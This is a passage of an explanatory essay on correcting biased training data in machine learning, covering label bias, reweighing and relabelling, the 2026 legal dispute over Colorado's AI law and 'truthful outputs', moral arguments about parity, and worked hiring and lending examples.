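Blum and Stangl's results depend on the groups having equal base rates. They accept that this assumption may be unrealistic in some settings, but note that for some crimes, arrest rates differ greatly between groups that offend at similar rates.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) relaxes several of the other assumptions. The best rule can be wrong more often about some people than about others, up to a limit. The result also extends to any population if the model may decline to decide uncertain cases, or if the best rule wouldn't change when the data changed slightly. For the original setting, the paper shows that the conditions for equal opportunity are necessary as well as sufficient. It also gives conditions for demographic parity, which become the same as those for equal opportunity if labels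 are wrong but nobody is missing.

Sharma and Deshpande still assume that the best rule is fair. They also find that recovery can fail if the same biases act on the data repeatedly, as could happen when each new model learns from decisions that an earlier one influenced. They warn that their simple models of bias can't represent real biases, which develop through complex interactions over time.

Jiang and Nachum, in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019), try to infer the unbiased labels. They assume that the true labels satisfy a chosen measure of fairness, and that the biased labels differ from them as little as possible. If the measure is demographic parity, the true odds of a positive label are then the recorded odds multiplied by a constant for each group:

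$$\text{true odds}=e^{\lambda_a}\times\text{recorded odds}$$

The method finds $\lambda_a$ by trial because its value isn't known in advance. It fits a model, measures the gap in the model's predictions, gives more weight to the disadvantaged group's positives, and repeats these steps until the gap closes. This avoids a weakness of standard reweighing, which sets its weights from the gap in the records and can leave part of the gap in the predictions. But the method can't test whether the true labels satisfy the chosen measure. Blum and Stangl add that Jiang and Nachum don't consider label bias combined with people missing from the data.

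*Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (2024) tries to avoid biased labels by selecting the training examples that seem least affected by them. It does this without a set of clean labels, using a second model that hasn't learned from the same data. The approach made models fairer and more accurate in the paper's experiments, but it relies on the second model to identify who has been mislabelled.

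The records themselves can rule out some explanations of a gap. Favier and colleagues give an invented example with 100 job candidates.

| Highest degree | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 (100%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

At each level, the women's acceptance rate is two-thirds of the men's. This would happen if men and women with the same degree were equally suitable and recruiters wrongly rejected a third of the suitable women. Undoing that mistake would mean accepting 15 women, or 41%.

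These records don't fit the assumption that men and women have equal base rates. Recruiters accepted two-thirds of the women with doctorates, so if their prejudice affected suitable women at the same rate whatever their degree, they wrongly rejected at most a third of all suitable women. Women's true rate of suitability is then at most 41%, well below the men's 71%. Prejudice accounts for at most about 14 points of the 44-point gap, so closing the whole gap would go far beyond undoing it.

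With so few people, these rates could be partly due to chance. The pattern also doesn't prove prejudice, because women with the same degree could have been less suitable. Favier and colleagues stress that several explanations can fit the same data and choosing between them requires outside information.

### The argument over "truthful outputs"

In December 2025 the distortion objection became US federal policy. President Trump wrote in Executive Order 14365 that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid differences in treatment or impact between groups. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify laws that make models alter their "truthful outputs". He also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices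 overrides such laws.

Colorado passed its law in 2024 to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, education, banking and the like. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said Colorado would challenge the order in court, according to KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025).

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado AI Act on 9 April 2026. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists xAI's four claims: that the law restricts free speech, regulates business outside Colorado, is too vague, and violates equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case later that month. The department objected that the law makes companies prevent unintentional disparate impact, yet exempts some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination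 Law* (2026) reports that the department also accused the law of distorting models' outputs.

Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the law while the case continued. Such an order doesn't settle whether the law would have produced false results. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It focuses on notifying the people affected and, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but it wasn't the only reason. CFO Dive, a business news site, reports that Polis and other state officials had wanted to revisit the law since its passage because they worried about innovation and competition.

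The dispute continued even though Colorado had removed the duty. In July the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warned that a company may deceive consumers if it steers its system's outputs to comply with a state law, and cited Colorado's revised act as an example. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* suggests that a company could comply with both state law and the FTC's policy by prominently disclosing that its system puts state law ahead of the accuracy consumers expect.

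State attorneys general (2026) replied that AI models aren't inherently unbiased, and that efforts to remove unlawful bias are "a feature, not a bug". EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argued that obeying a state law isn't deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to override such laws.

Colorado's 2024 law defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, but Trump's description of it left out the word "unlawful". A gap between groups that an organisation can justify isn't unlawful under the usual disparate impact test, so a lender with an accurate model of risk would have had a defence. Companies could also have complied without falsifying anything, for example by choosing the fairer of two equally accurate models.

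Whether an output is "truthful" also depends on what it is supposed to describe. The hospital algorithm's scores were truthful about costs but misleading about illness, which the hospital wanted to measure. The executive order's concern does apply to the lender with accurate records, which would tell some applicants in group B that they have an 86% chance of repaying when the true figure is 79%.

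### When the objection holds

The objection is strongest when the label records a fact and nobody relevant is missing from the data. Kamiran and Calders give the example of a bank that can't see whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage if they lost their job. If that help is less common in one ethnic group, the group's higher default rate is real. Removing the difference from the data would make the bank's estimates of risk wrong on average, so any argument for doing it has to be moral or legal.

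The objection is partly right when prejudice explains some of a gap and real differences explain the rest. In the table of degrees, raising women's acceptance rate to 41% would make the records more accurate if the assumptions about prejudice hold. Raising it further, to the men's rate, would make them less accurate. A correction that compares only men and women with the same degree could correct for prejudice without overcorrecting.

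Correcting a dataset brings it closer to the truth, rather than distorting it, if the labels are prejudiced judgements and the correction is applied to the people the prejudice affected. This is true even if the corrected data look less accurate in every test against the old records.

An organisation often can't tell which case it is in, because its records can be the same in both. In the earlier example, recruiters recorded 25 of the 100 people in group B as suitable. If 50 really were suitable, reweighing reduces the model's mistakes about group B from 50 to 20. If the recruiters were right about all 100, it increases them from 25 to 35.

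Reweighing therefore prevents 30 mistakes if the labels are biased and causes 10 if they aren't. With these numbers, an employer should reweigh if it thinks the chance of bias is more than one in four, assuming that all mistakes are equally bad and that these two explanations are the only possible ones. The employer can't tell from its records which explanation is true, but it could find out by, for example, hiring some of the people in group B whom the uncorrected model rejects and seeing how well they do the job.

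## When is correcting the training data justified?

A gap between two groups in training data can come from people missing from the data, wrong labels or a real difference between the groups. Each source needs a different remedy, but relabelling, reweighing and resampling treat them all alike because these methods use only the size of the gap.

### Three histories behind the same records

Suppose an employer has records of 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Recruiters marked 50 applicants in group A and 30 in group B as suitable. At least three histories could have produced these numbers.

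| Source of the gap | What happened in group B | Truly suitable in group B | What would put the records right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing people | 40 suitable people never got into the records | 70 of 140 | Finding them, or counting each of the 30 recorded as 2.33 people |
| Wrong labels | Recruiters rejected 20 suitable people | 50 of 100 | Changing those 20 labels |
| A real difference | Fewer people had the chance to learn the work | 30 of 100 | Nothing, because the records are right |

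In all three cases, standard relabelling would promote 10 people in group B and demote 10 in group A, so that both groups had a rate of 40%. If the difference is real, or if people are missing, every label was already right and relabelling adds 20 errors. If recruiters rejected 20 suitable people, relabelling corrects at most 10 of those mistakes and adds 10 new ones in group A, so the total number of errors doesn't fall. The demotions make sense only if recruiters had favoured group A as well as marking down group B.

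Reweighing works better when people are missing from the records. It gives the groups equal rates, which is correct here, but sets them at 40% instead of 50%. In a model that includes group membership, the predicted odds are a third too low for everyone. This doesn't matter to an employer that ranks applicants for a fixed number of jobs, but it would matter to a lender that reads the score as a probability. Weights based on each person's chance of appearing in the records avoid this error, if the organisation can estimate that chance.

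A real difference between groups may still have an unjust cause, such as bad schools. Changed labels would then describe how people might have turned out in a fairer world, and a model trained on them would predict less accurately how people will do now.

### What every method assumes

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argue that every method for making an algorithm fair assumes something about how records relate to the qualities they stand for. A college may want determined students but have only their answers to a survey about determination. An employer wants someone who knows the job but has to go by years of experience. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) applies the same distinction to labels, where a loan default stands for a lack of creditworthiness. Nobody can observe these qualities directly or check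 the assumption from the records alone.

Friedler and colleagues think that methods which change the training data rely on the assumption that "we're all equal", which means that the groups have much the same underlying qualities. A gap in the records must then come from how those qualities were measured, and giving the groups equal results corrects the error. They cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college entrance test, worked differently for African American students. The opposing assumption is "what you see is what you get", which means that people who look alike in the records are alike in reality. An organisation is then fair if it treats similar records similarly.

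Neither trusting the records nor equalising the groups works if the records exaggerate a real difference. Suppose two groups' true abilities average 70 and 60, but the records show 70 and 50. An employer that trusts the records will treat the gap as twice its real size, while one that equalises the groups will erase a real 10-point difference. The right correction adds 10 points to the second group's scores, but the employer can only make it if it knows the size of the error.

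"We're all equal" can also be a moral claim. Someone may accept that the groups differ today but hold that the decision should ignore differences people couldn't control. Friedler and colleagues treat the factual and moral claims as one assumption because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, separate the two claims by distinguishing the potential people are born with, the abilities they develop and the records of those abilities. They call distortion in the records "measurement bias", and whatever makes people with equal potential develop unequal abilities "life's bias".

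The philosopher Reuben Binns gives an example in which women's credit histories look worse than men's. Lenders may have been more lenient when men paid late, which is measurement bias. Or women may find it harder to repay because they are more often single parents, which is life's bias. Correcting the histories for lenders' leniency would improve predictions of who will repay, but correcting them for single parenthood would make the predictions worse, even if there is a moral case for it.

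### Should anyone correct by group?

People who reject all correction by group want an organisation to judge each applicant on the best available evidence and by the same standard. Relabelling changes people's records because of their group, and it may change the records of the wrong people.

Equal results can also harm people in both groups. In the 2023 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel, with three co-authors, consider a recommendation to test American adults for diabetes if their risk is at least 1.5%. They estimate that this would mean testing 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans would bring both rates to 75%. But some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would then miss a useful test, and some white Americans at low risk would get a test they were better off without.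 The paper proves that for almost every possible distribution of risk, the policy that is best for each individual gives the groups unequal rates.

This is a good argument against forcing equal rates on accurate estimates, but it doesn't justify leaving known errors alone. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves describe predicting arrests for violent crime instead of minor crime, because researchers think policing distorts violent-crime arrests less. They also favour using race or sex when it makes the estimates more accurate.

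A second position is that only measurement errors should be corrected. Hertweck and colleagues point out that if two people contribute equally but only one is rewarded, because the records overrate that person, the advantage is unearned. Correcting the error also gives the employer better workers. People who disagree about social justice can agree on correcting such errors, provided there is evidence of them.

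It is hard to explain why correction should stop at measurement bias. Measurement bias seems unfair partly because people can't control how others measure them. They also can't control which family or neighbourhood they are born into, so the same reason seems to apply to much of life's bias.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, defend a third position, that organisations should also try to offset past injustice. They call a measure of fairness "bias preserving" if a model that copied every label would always satisfy it. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration are bias preserving. So is unawareness, if the model can copy the labels without using the protected attribute. An organisation that relies on such measures accepts whatever inequality its records contain, often without deciding to. Demographic parity is "bias transforming", because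 a model that copied every label might violate it.

The main example is the algorithm that set exam grades in England in 2020, after the pandemic stopped exams. It adjusted pupils' grades to fit their schools' past results, so strong pupils at weak schools got lower grades than they deserved. This disproportionately affected Black, Asian and other minority ethnic pupils. Officials then used teachers' predictions instead, which fixed the technical fault but not the unequal schooling behind the past results.

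Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming measures for decisions in areas with a history of unacceptable inequality, where the law aims at more than identical treatment. They prefer a conditional version of parity, which requires equal rates across groups among people who share an accepted factor, such as salary. They acknowledge that imposing parity on lending without further thought could lead to loans that people can't repay, bankrupting some of those it was meant to help.

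Offsetting injustice requires a view about which inequalities are unjust. Luck egalitarians, who object to inequalities that people aren't responsible for, would consider more inequalities unjust than the philosopher John Rawls did. Some philosophers think it is never unjust for parents to give their children an advantage by reading them bedtime stories, even if the habit is more common in some cultures.

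Two imagined cases from Hertweck and colleagues suggest that agreeing an injustice occurred wouldn't settle whether to correct the data for it. In one, discrimination has forced many members of one group to live near polluting factories, and their babies more often develop a severe disease. A test during pregnancy predicts the disease perfectly, and treatment before birth prevents it but causes monthly migraines. Although the injustice is clear, treating both groups at the same rate would be wrong, because it would leave some sick children untreated or give healthy children migraines, without making any child better off.

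In the other case, drones rescue people from a flood. Sending the drones to the crowded city saves the most lives, but one group lives mostly in the suburbs, so its members are a tenth as likely as others to be rescued. Nobody forced them to live there, and the data contain no measurement errors. Hertweck and colleagues still think everyone deserves a similar chance of rescue, though they would balance this against the number of lives saved. This case is less convincing than the medical one, because more people die if the drones go to the suburbs.

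These cases suggest considering how a decision affects the person who receives it. A medical treatment or a loan can harm someone if the prediction is wrong, so equal rates are hard to defend when the predictions are good. The case for more equal sharing is much stronger for rescue or a free training course, which benefit almost anyone, and jobs fall somewhere in between.

Even when an organisation has good reason to offset an injustice, rewriting accurate labels is a poor way to do it. It hides what the organisation is giving up, and anyone who reuses the model's scores will mistake them for predictions. Keeping the scores accurate and openly setting a different threshold is more honest, although it is legally risky in American hiring. Corbett-Davies and Goel similarly argue that, in admissions, a college that decides directly how to balance diversity and academic preparation can do better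 on both than one that adopts any of several popular definitions of fairness.

### Finding out where a gap comes from

Matched applications are the most direct test for prejudice. The tester sends out applications that are identical except for a name or another sign of group membership, and compares the responses. Wachter and colleagues cite an American experiment in which university scientists assessed identical résumés for a laboratory manager job. Both male and female scientists rated the applicant as less competent and offered a lower salary when the résumé had a woman's name. Kilbertus mentions a randomised study in India in which teachers gave lower marks to exams that seemed to come from lower-caste children. An employer can test its own labels in the same way by asking recruiters to judge old applications again under different names.

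This test measures the effect of the name and misses unfair rules that apply to everyone, such as an excessive penalty for career breaks. It also covers only the stage the tester imitates, so it can't detect prejudice at the interview. Today's recruiters may decide differently from those who made the original decisions, particularly if they know someone is testing them.

Another test compares people who were only just accepted. If a bank demands more of group B, the group B borrowers who barely qualify should repay more often than the group A borrowers who barely qualify. Comparing all borrowers can mislead. Suppose the bank lends to anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. In group A, half the borrowers have an 81% chance and half have 99%, while in group B, half have 81% and half have 85%. Group A repays 90% of the time and group B 83%, which makes it look as if the bank was easier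 on group B, even though it applied the same standard to both. The borrowers who barely qualified repay 81% of the time in both groups.

Few people are close to any threshold, so this comparison needs a lot of data. With 100 borrowers near the threshold in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of several percentage points. A bank can also pass the test and still discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores people only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If both groups repay equally often within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated and borrowers near the threshold will repay at similar rates in both groups, but the bank still turns away creditworthy people in neighbourhoods with more defaults.

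A second label can reveal a fault in the first. An employer that has used supervisors' ratings could compare them with sales, and researchers found the health-cost algorithm's bias by comparing costs with illness. If the gap between groups is much smaller on the second label, the first may reflect prejudice or measure something different. But the second label can also be biased. For example, women may sell less because managers give men the best clients. Wachter and colleagues note that someone may fail probation because coworkers were hostile, and that an employer has probation results only for people it hired.

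The best way to learn about people who would normally be rejected is to accept some of them at random and see what happens. Kilbertus proposes decision rules that routinely do this, partly to learn from the outcome. Wachter and colleagues think banks are very unlikely to lend to people who fail their checks just to collect data. Limiting the experiment to people slightly below the threshold makes it cheaper but provides little information about people further down. Random acceptance also can't include people who never applied, and it still depends on someone recording the outcomes fairly.

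None of these tests can establish whether a real difference is unjust. That takes evidence about its causes and a moral judgement about them.

### An order of steps

Correcting the data by group depends on assumptions that can be wrong, so it makes sense to first try remedies that depend on fewer assumptions.

1. Write down what the decision is supposed to achieve, and look for the label that comes closest to it. If a better label exists, use it and measure the gap again.
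2. Compare the records with a list of everyone who applied or could have applied. If people are missing, collect data on them. If that is impossible, weight the records by each person's estimated chance of being included.
3. Test the labels for prejudice, using at least two kinds of evidence if possible. Correct only as much of the gap as the evidence supports, and lower one group's labels only if there is evidence that someone favoured that group.
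4. Leave the labels alone if the rest of the gap seems to be real. Look for features that predict better for the disadvantaged group, and for equally accurate models with smaller gaps.
5. Decide whether there is a good reason to offset what remains. If there is, do it openly, through training, wider recruitment or, where the law allows, different thresholds.
6. Check the new decisions against outcomes that the organisation trusts, and count how many people in each group gained or lost.

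Wachter and colleagues advise organisations to presume that harmful inequality exists unless someone has disproved it or shown that it is justified. This is a sensible reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish whether an organisation's labels are wrong, because social inequality can produce real differences between groups as well as false records.

### A hiring case

A firm has records of everyone who applied for its sales jobs, 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Recruiters marked 300 of the men and 180 of the women as suitable, a gap of 12 percentage points. The firm would rather predict sales, but it has sales figures only for the people it hired.

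The firm takes 500 of the women's applications, chosen at random, and gives them to recruiters who haven't seen them before. 18% pass with the women's names on them, and 26% pass with either men's names or no names. Men's applications pass 30% of the time with or without names. The sales figures are also evidence of bias against women, since the women recruiters only just accepted have sold more than the men they only just accepted, and the firm has checked that both groups got similar clients.

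This is good evidence that prejudice lowered women's pass rate by about 8 points and didn't raise men's. Correction is justified, and the best way to do it is to have recruiters judge all 2,000 applications again without names. The firm then gets better labels without guessing which women its recruiters wronged. If that costs too much, it could relabel about 80 of the rejected women, choosing those who came closest to passing among women with similar experience.

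The standard formula would instead relabel 60 women as suitable and 60 men as unsuitable, so that 24% of each group is marked as suitable. At least 20 suitable women would still be marked as unsuitable, and 60 suitable men would now be marked as unsuitable too.

The other 4 points come from women's shorter experience in sales. If experience predicts how much people sell, the firm should leave this part of the gap in its data. It could still offer training or advertise more widely. The nameless applications may contain other signs of sex, such as hobbies, so 8 points could be an underestimate.

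### A lending case

A lender approves 70% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B. As in the earlier lending examples, a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns, so the lender approves applicants with at least an 86% predicted chance of repayment. The label in its training data is whether the borrower repaid. Software applies the same definition of default to everyone, and a check of the accounts finds no sign that staff excused defaults more often for one group.

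The lender's records don't show whether the people it refused would have repaid. The lender therefore lends to 300 randomly chosen applicants from each group with scores between 80% and 86%. In group A 249 repay (83%), and in group B 246 do (82%), about what the scores predicted. The 105 defaults cost as much as the lender earns on 630 good loans. The other 495 loans were repaid, so the experiment's net cost equals the profit on 135 good loans.

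With 300 people in each group, the experiment could miss a difference of about 5 points, and it provides no evidence about applicants with scores below 80%. Still, it gives the lender no reason to think its records understate how often group B repays. The gap in approvals seems to come from differences in income and savings, which may well have unjust causes.

Relabelling or reweighing would be a mistake here, because it would cause more members of group B to default. The lender could instead collect information that its scores leave out, such as whether applicants pay their rent on time, which might identify more good borrowers in group B. It could also offer smaller loans that people are more likely to repay.

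The lender could also openly lower the threshold for group B where the law allows. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. But if the threshold were an 80% chance of repayment, one in five borrowers who just qualify would default, so the lender would need evidence that the benefits outweigh that harm.

The answer would change if 92% of the refused applicants in group B had repaid. The scores would then be too low for group B, and the lender should add the new loans to its training data and refit the model.
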